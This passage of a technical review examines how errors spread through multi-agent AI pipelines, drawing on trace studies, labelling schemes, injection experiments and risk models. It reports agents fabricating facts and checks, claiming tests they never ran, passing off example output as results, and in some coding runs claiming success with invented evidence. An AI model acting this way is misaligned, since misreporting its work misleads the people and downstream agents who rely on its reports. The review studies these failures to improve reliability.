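Three pieces of evidence went against the claim: the font message, the executor's remark that the chart needed human help, and the last line of the executor's report, "The above output is just an example". The executor had all three. The planner's input included that last line, but the planner did not mention it.

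A reader could reasonably place the origin one step earlier, at the script, which could never have tested anything without a person present. But although the script was a poor choice, an honest report of its output would have done no harm. Either way, the trace suggests that the planner should accept the word "tested" only with a record of the test that it can read itself. An automatic score of the finished code would not have revealed this problem, because the run would have passed if the code happened to work.

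### What 95 failed runs showed

Wang and colleagues applied the full 38-field version of this procedure to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, but 88 of those runs came from only two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. The 88 runs are from Who&When, a collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In Magentic-One, an orchestrating agent directs others that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. In CaptainAgent, a manager agent assembles a new team for each question.

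The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. The false state then went through a median of five recorded reuses, or hops, before the symptom appeared. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

The largest group of origins (42%) was wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it had never obtained or claimed a check it had never carried out. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" in place of a real key, and the tool reported success. Misread or dropped observations made up 11%. They seem to have travelled furthest before surfacing, with a median of 8.5 steps against 5 for fabrications, but there were only ten of them. In ten CaptainAgent runs, the error entered before any work began, because the manager gave its team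 a garbled or substituted task and the agents never saw the user's question.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), an agent either had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). For example, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

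An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The flag usually came from the agent that had made the error or from its orchestrator, and it came from another agent in only three runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or a retry. Four responses removed part of the false state, and none removed all of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in a different form.

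The study also examines which safeguards would have both detected the error and been able to act on it. More than one safeguard could count for the same run.

| Safeguard | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the working agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| A task description and limits fixed before work starts | 64 (67%) | 17 |
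| Rechecking a belief against the environment before acting on it | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| A rule that ends or escalates a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |

Provenance ranks highest in the last column because a ban on storing unsourced claims would have stopped the fabrications. Restoring a saved state of the agent from just before the error's origin would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it. Even in the 35, something else would first have to find the origin, because a saved state can't detect errors. All of these judgements come from reading the logs, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun any system with a safeguard in place.

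The study covers only failed runs, so its results on evidence and response can't show how often agents in general ignore evidence or fail to recover. If an agent notices a contradiction and recovers, the run will often succeed and never enter the collection. The protocol also nearly guarantees the finding that no response fully worked, because it records the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, and a fully corrected error would rarely qualify. The results therefore don't conflict with *MASIF*'s finding that multi-agent systems absorb or repair most step-level failures.

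The records may also be unreliable, because a language model, Claude, filled them in from the logs, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how often a human would agree. Their best substitute is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When, which mark a decisive step in each run. The step Claude marked as the error's origin fell within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. The figure was 45% on the longer Magentic-One runs and 66% on the short CaptainAgent runs, but a CaptainAgent run has only about nine steps, so a random guess would land that close about 30% of the time.

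Tracing each failure to a single origin is a simplification, since in 26 runs a second, unrelated error also contributed. The two main systems also differed: fabrications started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of the Magentic-One failures, so the pooled figures may not describe a third system. The systems are also old. The CaptainAgent teams ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a current model may well overlook less. I would rely on the study for the kinds of paths errors take and treat its percentages as rough.

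### What failure labels record and miss

Work on agent failures usually starts with two labelling schemes from 2025. One is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups: specification and design faults, misalignment between agents, and checking faults. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that MAST's developers derived the modes from experts' analysis of logs, then used a language model to apply them at scale. The labels are easy to assign and useful for counting failures, but they describe symptoms rather than causes.

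Wang and colleagues found the MAST mode "incorrect verification" in 44 of their runs. The error began with a wrong decision in 16 of those runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A verifier would have needed to check something different in each group. The HyperAgent run carries the MAST labels "disobey role specification" and "information withholding". Neither label indicates that an example became a test result between the executor and the planner.

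MAST also reflects the systems it was built from, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of MAST's failure modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context. Other failures that MAST doesn't cover then appear, such as one agent never discovering what another can do.

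The Who&When labels identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Three experts looked for the *decisive error* in 184 failed runs. Zhang and colleagues define a mistake as decisive if the run would succeed once that action was corrected and the later actions were adjusted to be correct too, with everything before it unchanged. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

This test is loose if read literally. When every later action is correct, fixing almost any early mistake leads to success, even one that the agents later repaired themselves. This probably explains most of the 11 runs in which Wang and colleagues placed the origin later than the label did, because the labelled step in those runs was usually a real error that the agents later fixed. In practice, the experts also had to judge how serious each mistake was. They spent 84 hours on the work and marked between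 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

In 37 of the 88 shared runs, the error began before the labelled step, by a median of three steps. Usually a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent at the labelled step acted on it. An engineer who improved only that agent would leave the assumption in place for the next agent.

A text search revealed a bigger gap. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, usually the web-browsing agent. Some of those labels may be fair, since a run could have been failing before the filter stopped it, but better browsing would not have prevented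 the crash. This result doesn't depend on the annotating model. It is a good reason to start a trace by identifying which component produced the final output.

Language models cannot yet reliably replace human readers in tracing errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do the labelling, its best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. Newer models are still unreliable. On TRAVERSE, a 2026 collection of 2,518 human-annotated runs cited by Wang and colleagues, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake less than a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to locate the origins of errors in their own study, so those findings should be treated with caution.

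Automated labels are more useful across many runs than for any single run. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried were wrong about many individual runs, but each correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One logs. Injecting errors deliberately also avoids some of the guesswork about where an error entered.

### Failed runs next to successful ones

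*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison group, which Wang and colleagues lack. It covers 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, of which 610 succeeded. Claude drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label. Each agent worked alone, so the claims it inherited came from its own earlier steps.

They marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. These occurred at median steps of about 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The agent typically had one step between the decisive error and the point of no return, although 44% of errors left three or more steps.

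In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project. A single command to display the current folder would have revealed the mistake at step 3.

Unverified assumptions of this sort were the most common cause of failure, at 30.7% of decisive errors. In 57.9% of decisive errors, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it needed and already had, while 32.8% came from a lack of knowledge or skill. The evidence was also often available in the multi-agent runs.

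In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, usually within about five steps. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before the point of no return.

That gap suggests that acting on evidence matters more than receiving it, but timing probably exaggerates the gap. A successful run has no point of no return, so the agent can respond at any time during the run. In a failed run, the first visible evidence often arrives after that point, when a response no longer counts. Harder tasks may also produce evidence that is harder to interpret.

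In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success in its final report and backed the claim with fabricated evidence. The fabrication usually began around the time the run became unrecoverable. This is the most worrying result for pipelines that pass such an agent's output to another agent, because the next agent would receive a result that looks finished and is falsely marked as verified.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could identify a lost run from its log so far. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of lost runs when given only the task's name with the log, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. Most warnings came too late, and the monitor flagged fewer than one run in ten before the point of no return. The agents studied used 2025 models that passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, so the failure rates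 are out of date, but a silent command would mislead a newer agent that didn't check in the same way.

### Errors that begin in the first step

All of this tracing depends on someone's judgement about where a run went wrong. Barrak avoided that by using multiple-choice questions, so the answer at every handoff could be checked against a known correct one. A *planner* proposes an answer, an *executor* solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a *critic* reviews both. Barrak ran eight line-ups of three models and recorded how often the planner was wrong.

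| Model as planner | AGIEval (standardised exams) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 got 46% of the programming questions wrong when it answered alone, but only 3.9% of the same questions wrong as planner. The planner goes first and receives no handoff, so a better handoff can't explain the improvement. The prompt or the answer format probably explains it, and may also explain part of the benefit that Barrak credits to structured handoffs.

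Barrak also reports how often the later roles repaired a wrong answer or harmed a right one.

| Model | Executor repaired | Executor harmed | Critic repaired | Critic harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These are shares of all the questions a model handled, including those where it had nothing to repair, so they are much lower than correction rates. Barrak describes them as totals across all experiments, but they match the question counts for AGIEval alone. If they cover only AGIEval, the planners gave 377 wrong answers, and later roles made 179 repairs and caused 30 harms, which leaves 228 wrong final answers, exactly the number that the published accuracy figures imply.

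Executors corrected 101 of the 377 wrong answers they inherited (27%), and critics corrected 78 of the 287 that reached them (27%). At least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers (87%) began with the planner. That share is high partly because the planner in this design attempts the whole question. It might be lower in a pipeline where the first step only divides up the work.

The repair figures also understate how well Gemini corrects errors, because it often had few to correct. Assuming each model made about as many planning mistakes in one line-up as in another, Claude as executor corrected about half of the errors it inherited, Gemini about one in seven, and GPT-4o about one in twelve. This comparison still isn't quite fair, because about two-thirds of the errors Claude inherited came from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, while GPT-4o mostly inherited its own.

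## Estimating how much error reaches the final output

A common way to estimate a pipeline's reliability is to multiply the reliability of its steps. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. This *product rule* usefully shows how small error rates add up, but it assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier error. Agent pipelines usually break both assumptions.

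If each of ten steps is 95% accurate, the share of error-free runs can range from 50%, if no two steps fail on the same task, to 95%, if they all fail on the same tasks. It is probably above the 60% expected if steps failed independently, because steps often run on the same model, read the same documents and face the same difficult task, and so tend to fail together.

The product rule also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole run fail. In the *MASIF* study, multi-agent systems absorbed or repaired most step-level failures, and in Barrak's tests executors and critics each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received.

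### Adding a correction rate

A better estimate needs two numbers. Let e be the chance that a step spoils a correct input, and let c be its correction rate. If x(k) is the share of runs in which a particular claim is wrong after step k, then

x(k) = x(k−1)(1 − c) + (1 − x(k−1))e

The first term covers runs that were already wrong and stay wrong. The second covers runs that were right until this step spoiled them.

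Suppose that every claim starts out correct, so x(0) = 0, and that each step spoils 5% of correct claims (e) and corrects 20% of wrong ones (c). After the first step, 5% of claims are wrong. The second step leaves four-fifths of those wrong (4%) and spoils 5% of the remaining 95% (4.75%), for a total of 8.75%. The share of wrong claims reaches 13.7% after four steps and 18.9% after ten. Without correction, it would be 18.5% after four steps and 40.1% after ten.

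The growth slows because each successive step has more errors to correct and fewer correct claims to spoil. The two effects balance when x = e/(e + c), which is 20% here, so x never goes above 20% however long the pipeline is, whereas without correction it could rise toward 100%.

| Chance of spoiling a correct input (e) | Correction rate (c) | Wrong after 4 steps | Wrong after 10 steps | Ceiling |
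|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 13.7% | 18.9% | 20% |
| 5% | 40% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 11.1% |

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the rate of new errors, e, to the correction rate, c, so doubling c lowers it exactly as much as halving e. In a short pipeline, halving e is better because the early steps have few inherited errors to correct.

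These figures are per claim. As with the AI scribes' notes, the share of briefings with at least one error would be much higher.

Assuming a constant correction rate is also optimistic, because errors can get harder to recognise as they move downstream. Singh and Pawar found that their auditor caught fewer altered figures in later outputs. In an extreme case, each step corrects 20% of the errors made by the step just before it but never corrects older ones. The share wrong is then 15.8% after four steps and 33.9% after ten, and the ceiling goes back to 100% because old errors accumulate. The four-step figure is close to the 13.7% under constant correction, so a test on a short pipeline could badly mislead someone who plans to build a long one.

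### When later steps reduce error

If the first step is much worse than the later ones, the share of wrong claims starts above the later steps' balance point, e/(e + c), and falls towards it rather than rising.

This happened in Barrak's chain of planner, executor and critic. On the exam questions, about 18% of answers were wrong after the planner, 14% after the executor and 11% after the critic. The critics corrected 27% of wrong answers and spoiled only about 1% of right ones, which puts their balance point near 4%. Adding more critics would probably not reduce the share of wrong answers to 4%. Questions that three agents in a row have answered wrongly are likely to be harder than average, so the next critic would correct fewer than 27% of them.

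Adding a reviewing step lowers the share of errors only if the share of wrong inputs is above the reviewer's balance point, e/(e + c). When nearly all inputs are right, even a fairly good reviewer can introduce more errors than it fixes, as GPT-4o did when it took over the last step of a chain that had been scoring 99.2%.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also found that errors became rarer along a chain, at least by one measure. They ran 500 chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score, where 0 means every claim is fully supported, fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, or 64% of the first score. But factual accuracy fell slightly over the same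 chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The scoring method may explain how both could fall. It splits each answer into separate claims, compares these with a list of reference facts, and combines the result with a language model's judgement. Part of the score treats a claim as unsupported if it doesn't resemble anything on the list, so a later agent could improve the score by cutting or softening doubtful claims without correcting anything. If that happened, many of the apparent improvements were errors dropped rather than corrected, and some true statements may have been dropped too. A builder who sees a falling hallucination score should also check how much correct content remains.

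### Predicting how far an injected error will travel

The two-rate model uses the same rates for every step and treats a claim as either right or wrong. Real agents differ in their rates, and an error can change form as it passes between them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method that measures each agent separately and then combines the measurements to predict what happens to the whole system.

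The experimenters first run a system on a question, then run it again with an injected error and everything else the same. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives four scores between 0 and 1, for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

Yu and colleagues use many such pairs to fit two matrices, or tables of numbers, for each agent. The first describes how changes in upstream messages and outside information alter the agent's input. The second, the agent's response matrix, describes how changes in its input alter its output. It has a row and a column for each of the four kinds of error, because one kind can lead to another. For example, a false date in the input might produce an output that no longer agrees with its source.

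To predict the effect of an error on the final output, REPA multiplies these matrices along each route through the system and adds the results. With only one type of error, the matrices would be single numbers. Suppose the first agent passes on 0.6 of any change in its input, and the second passes on 0.5 of what it receives. A change of 1.0 at the start would produce a change of 0.3 at the end. If a second route carried another 0.1 to the same output, the predicted change would be 0.4. When an agent runs several times in a feedback loop, the method counts each run as a separate step.

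Yu and colleagues tested these predictions on questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents. They measured how susceptible each setup was to injected errors and compared the results with REPA's ranking. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial change and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47, so measuring the agents individually provides useful information.

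REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, its average rank correlation was 0.81, but its error in predicting size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. REPA is therefore better suited to finding the most vulnerable part of a system than to forecasting how much damage an error will do.

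REPA's predictions describe how an agent responds to errors that experimenters inserted, so they also aren't failure rates. An agent may be very sensitive to a mistake that almost never occurs in practice. A change may also be harmless, since the clean run may itself be wrong and replacing one false statement with another counts as a change. To estimate a failure rate, an engineer would also need to know how often each type of error occurs and how often the changed output is wrong.

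The scoring also has a weakness. The language model that scored the changes for these predictions received information about the injected error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. This could have made the scores for different agents agree more than they should. Yu and colleagues later checked how well the scoring model agreed with stronger models, but they used a different scoring procedure and note that the check doesn't validate the earlier measurements.

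They recommend about 100 measurements per agent. In their test, the uncertainty with 100 measurements was 19–24% of the uncertainty with five. The uncertainty of any average falls by about this much with twenty times as much data, so 100 is a reasonable number rather than a threshold for reliable estimates.

### Using the estimates to place evidence

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent to receive extra evidence, which they retrieved for each question from a collection of documents. Across the three models, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over using no retrieved evidence, while using 16% more tokens. These tests had no injected errors, so the gain is in ordinary performance.

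The single-agent approach used only 55–60% as many tokens as giving the same passages to every agent. Its accuracy was 2 points lower on the 9-billion-parameter model, more than 2 points lower on the 14-billion-parameter model, and 4 points higher on the 122-billion-parameter model. It also did better than giving the passages only to the agents at the start, and used fewer tokens.

The comparison did not include a condition where a randomly chosen agent received the passages. Another agent might have used them just as well, so it is unclear how much of the gain over no evidence came from choosing the right agent.

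Yu and colleagues also ran a separate repair experiment that did include a random baseline. They disabled one or two agents by replacing their instructions with an order to return a placeholder, then let each repair method restore one agent's original instructions. REPA's choices raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%, and worked better than restoring a random agent, the final agent, or the agent whose output had changed most. However, an agent that returns a placeholder is easier to spot than one that returns a plausible false figure, and REPA also had an undamaged run of the same question for comparison.

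### Estimating risk from a finished run

REPA ranks setups by how they respond to a known error. An operator with a thousand finished reports instead needs to decide which ones a person should check. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a method called Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop).

A downstream agent that changes an answer may repair or harm it. IE-Prop therefore learns two effects for each handoff, one for a correct sender and one for an incorrect sender, and weights them by the estimated chance that the sender is wrong.

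The calculation uses log-odds, a scale on which separate effects on a probability can be added. Suppose a receiving agent's output alone suggests a 27% risk of error, a log-odds value of about −1, and the agent has changed the sender's answer. The model estimates that this change adds 2 to the log-odds if the sender was right and subtracts 1 if the sender was wrong.

If the sender has a 20% risk of being wrong, the weighted effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. This brings the receiver's log-odds to 0.4, a risk of about 60%. If the sender has an 80% risk, the same change lowers the receiver's risk to about 20%. The receiver's estimated risk then feeds into the calculation for the next agent.

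Ganguly and colleagues trained and tested IE-Prop on four-agent systems that answered arithmetic, medical and web-based questions with known answers. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen wrong final answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Including the messages between agents raised this score by about 0.05 on average, compared with using only the receiving agent's output and confidence. The gain was about 0.02 when agents worked in a line, 0.07 when each agent saw all previous outputs, and 0.06 when a final agent summarised the work of several specialists.

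Carrying risk forward over several steps raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655 when the agents were arranged in a line. Even then, the method ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one only about two times in three. It scored up to 0.89 on arithmetic with specialist agents and the largest model, but it was close to guessing on medical questions with the smallest model.

All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the scores may differ for current systems. An operator would need training runs with checkable answers. IE-Prop can also score a handoff only after the receiving agent has produced its output, so it can flag an answer for review but can't prevent the agent's mistake.

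### Parallel agents and the 17-fold figure

Agents can also work in parallel. If several agents handle different parts of a task and the result needs every part to be right, the product rule applies across the agents instead of along the chain. If they answer the same question and vote, some errors cancel out. Three independent agents that are each wrong 20% of the time will produce a wrong majority at most 10.4% of the time. But if they all receive the same false document and rely on it, voting won't correct the error.

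*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold, while agents under a central coordinator amplify them only about 4-fold. A Google Research post with the same title by two of the researchers, Kim and Liu (2026), describes amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The finding is widely repeated. For example, the software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that independent agents can amplify errors about 17 times.

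Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 and 4.4 figures from the tokens in run logs. The figures are meant to show how coordination failures compound as agents interact, relative to a single agent set at 1.0. They don't count wrong final answers, so the study did not find that independent agents give 17 times as many.

The success rates are averages over 260 combinations of model, task set and layout. The last column gives the ratio of failure rates, calculated from these averages.

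| Layout | How agents communicate | Success rate | Amplification inside the run | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Separate work, combined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | A coordinator directs and checks the others | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
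| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The single agent failed 53% of the time, and independent agents failed about 18% more often than that. A 17-fold increase in failures would have been impossible, because even doubling a 53% failure rate would exceed 100%.

A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. If n agents work on separate parts of a task, each is wrong with probability p, and any error spoils the result, then the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. The independent systems that Kim and colleagues tested had three agents, so the limit for them is three times the failure rate of one agent. If a coordinator catches half of the errors, the limit falls to 1.5 times. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures as support, but neither can be a failure ratio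 of the kind the theorem describes.

Checking reduced errors in the study by Kim and colleagues, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The three layouts in which agents could check one another's work averaged 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. More communication did not always help. Numerical drift, the study's term for accumulated rounding and unit mistakes, affected 20.9–24.1% of cases with a single agent, 18.3% with a central coordinator and 26.4% in the hybrid layout.

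The amplification figure also added little information about performance once the statistical model included other features of the systems. Its main effect was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.658). The analysis used a single amplification value per layout for all six task sets, so it had little chance of separating the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between layouts.

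### How layout and the source of an error interact

Which layout works best depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues found that central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question at the same time. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, central coordination lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and the rate for independent agents was only 17.0%.

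Spreading errors account for only part of those losses. Each system in the experiment had about the same total token budget, so a team had to divide its tokens among its agents and use some for messages. In the planning task, the coordinator assigned one agent to look up a recipe that was available instantly and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. A team with a larger token budget might lose less.

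The ranking of layouts also changes with the model. The main experiments used models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best systems. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on a web research task. With GPT-5.2, independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent, but they did 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 6% better with Gemini 3.0 Flash. A builder should therefore compare final error rates on their own task instead of choosing a layout from a published amplification figure.

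The loss of accuracy also depends on how many agents receive the original error. In the REPA experiments, Yu and colleagues put a factual error either in the input shared by several agents or in the input of one agent. Averaged over the six workflows, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had the correct information, which apparently kept the final answer right in many cases.

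Layout still affected accuracy when the error was shared. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a false source reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where the agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback loop. Testing only on clean inputs would have slightly favoured the mesh, even though it was far more vulnerable to a false source.

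## Testing whether a model re-examines what it is given

A correction rate measures how often a step fixes inherited errors, but not why it leaves the others uncorrected. The agent may miss evidence against the claim, or notice it and continue anyway. It may also have no evidence and no way to get any, in which case the best it could do is mark the claim as unverified.

Wang and colleagues found many runs in which agents overlooked contradicting evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. They studied only failed runs, so measuring how often an agent does this requires an experiment.

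### A paired test

The basic test runs the same case with a true claim and with a false one, changing nothing else. Yu and colleagues used matched runs like these to measure how errors spread through whole systems. The version below tests a single agent, such as the one that calculates growth in the ferry pipeline.

1. Choose cases with known answers, and save the exact input the agent receives, including its instructions and tools.
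2. Make a control version containing the true claim (£4.2 million) and an injected version containing the false one (£5.2 million). If a model writes the false claim into a passage of text, have it rewrite the control passage too, so that the two don't differ in style.
3. Run each version several times. Comparing control runs with one another shows how much the output varies by chance.
4. Score what each output does with the claim.
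5. Repeat the test with different evidence available, and then with the claim attributed to different sources.

| Measure | Runs it uses | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Injected | The output states the false claim as its own or builds on it |
| Detection | Injected | The output questions the claim or flags a conflict |
| Correction | Injected | The output replaces the false claim with the truth |
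| Wrongful rejection | Control | The output rejects or replaces the true claim |

Detection needs a separate score because an agent can flag a figure and then use it anyway. Wrongful rejection matters because an agent that rejected every claim would adopt no false ones but be useless. Suppose a stricter prompt cuts adoption of false claims from 60% to 20% but raises wrongful rejection of true ones from 2% to 12%. If 5% of incoming claims are false, then out of 1,000 claims the agent adopts 20 fewer false ones and rejects 95 more true ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile before an irreversible payment but not in a routine briefing.

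Searching outputs for the false value overstates how often agents adopt it, because the search also counts agents that mention the error and correct it. For example, an agent might write, "the first step reported £5.2 million, but the table shows £4.2 million." In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew an earlier finding because the scoring may not have distinguished between mentioning an error and adopting it.

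The evidence available to the agent determines what a failure means.

| What the agent can check | In the ferry pipeline | A good response | What adoption indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting evidence in its input | The annual report is attached | Correct the figure | It failed to notice the evidence, or noticed it and carried on |
| Evidence that a tool could fetch | The agent can open the report | Open it and correct the figure | It didn't look, or looked and ignored the result |
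| Nothing | The agent sees only the upstream message | Mark the figure as unverified, or ask | It lacked the means to check, and did not say so |

An agent may notice evidence without writing it down, so it can be hard to tell whether the agent missed it. A tester can ask the agent directly, in a separate run, whether the two figures agree. If it answers correctly, it can read the evidence, and the problem lies in what it does during the task.

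The engineer varies the attribution by keeping the claim the same and changing only its stated source, which could be the agent's own earlier work, another agent, the client or the annual report.

The same approach works on a whole pipeline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends removing or corrupting one stage's output, then checking whether later stages stop or mark the work as incomplete, and whether the pipeline can go back upstream for new evidence.

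A small test can rule out only high adoption rates. If an agent adopts none of 60 injected errors, its true adoption rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### An unconfirmed diagnosis in hospital records

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, ran a paired test on unconfirmed diagnoses using the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. A reader model received all the pre-discharge notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

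The injected errors imitate a mistake that an AI scribe might make. A clinician may mention a cancer's return only because the patient keeps asking about it, and write that it is unlikely. A scribe may then record it as a possibility that the doctors are considering. Liu and colleagues call this a *diagnostic overcall*, an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out.

For each test, Liu and colleagues chose a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's record. The model Qwen3.8-27B rephrased a passage from a note to create the control, then added the diagnosis to the rephrased passage as an open possibility to create the altered record. "Related" diagnoses often occur alongside the patient's main condition, and "unrelated" ones rarely do. The researchers counted a diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary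 of the control.

| Reader model | Related diagnoses carried forward | Unrelated diagnoses carried forward | Rated accuracy on original records (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

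Each figure comes from 171–179 related or 243–252 unrelated pairs. The main reader's higher rate for related diagnoses could be due to chance.

The two readers with the most accurate ordinary summaries carried forward the most false diagnoses, and the least accurate reader carried forward the fewest. A low rate of repeating false diagnoses is therefore weak evidence of careful checking, because the weaker readers may have dropped more of what was in the notes, true or false.

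The rates also depend on how the error is written. When a different model, Nemotron, added the diagnoses, the main reader carried forward only 10.2% of the related ones and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen added 16. Additions of similar length were carried forward at similar rates, though the subgroups were small. Anyone comparing two agents should give them identical injected text.

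Readers turned a possible diagnosis, such as "possible pneumonia", into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of pairs. The prompt probably helped, because it told them to write only from the notes and to hedge a finding wherever the notes did. Readers might drop the hedge without that instruction, and so might a system that condenses claims for an agent's memory.

When a hedge survives, the next clinician can see that a diagnosis is unconfirmed, but not that nothing in the record supports it. One of the paper's three authors, a clinician, reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which had come from an altered record. The clinician judged 14 of the 24 injections to be genuine overcalls and most of the others to be reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 overcalls had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

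Half of the reviewed pairs were chosen because the diagnosis had spread, so seven out of 14 does not estimate how often genuine overcalls spread. But the review suggests that many of the injected "errors" were not clearly errors, probably because Liu and colleagues selected them using billing codes and word searches. The headline rates are best read as how often a reader repeats an added possibility, whether or not a doctor would object to it.

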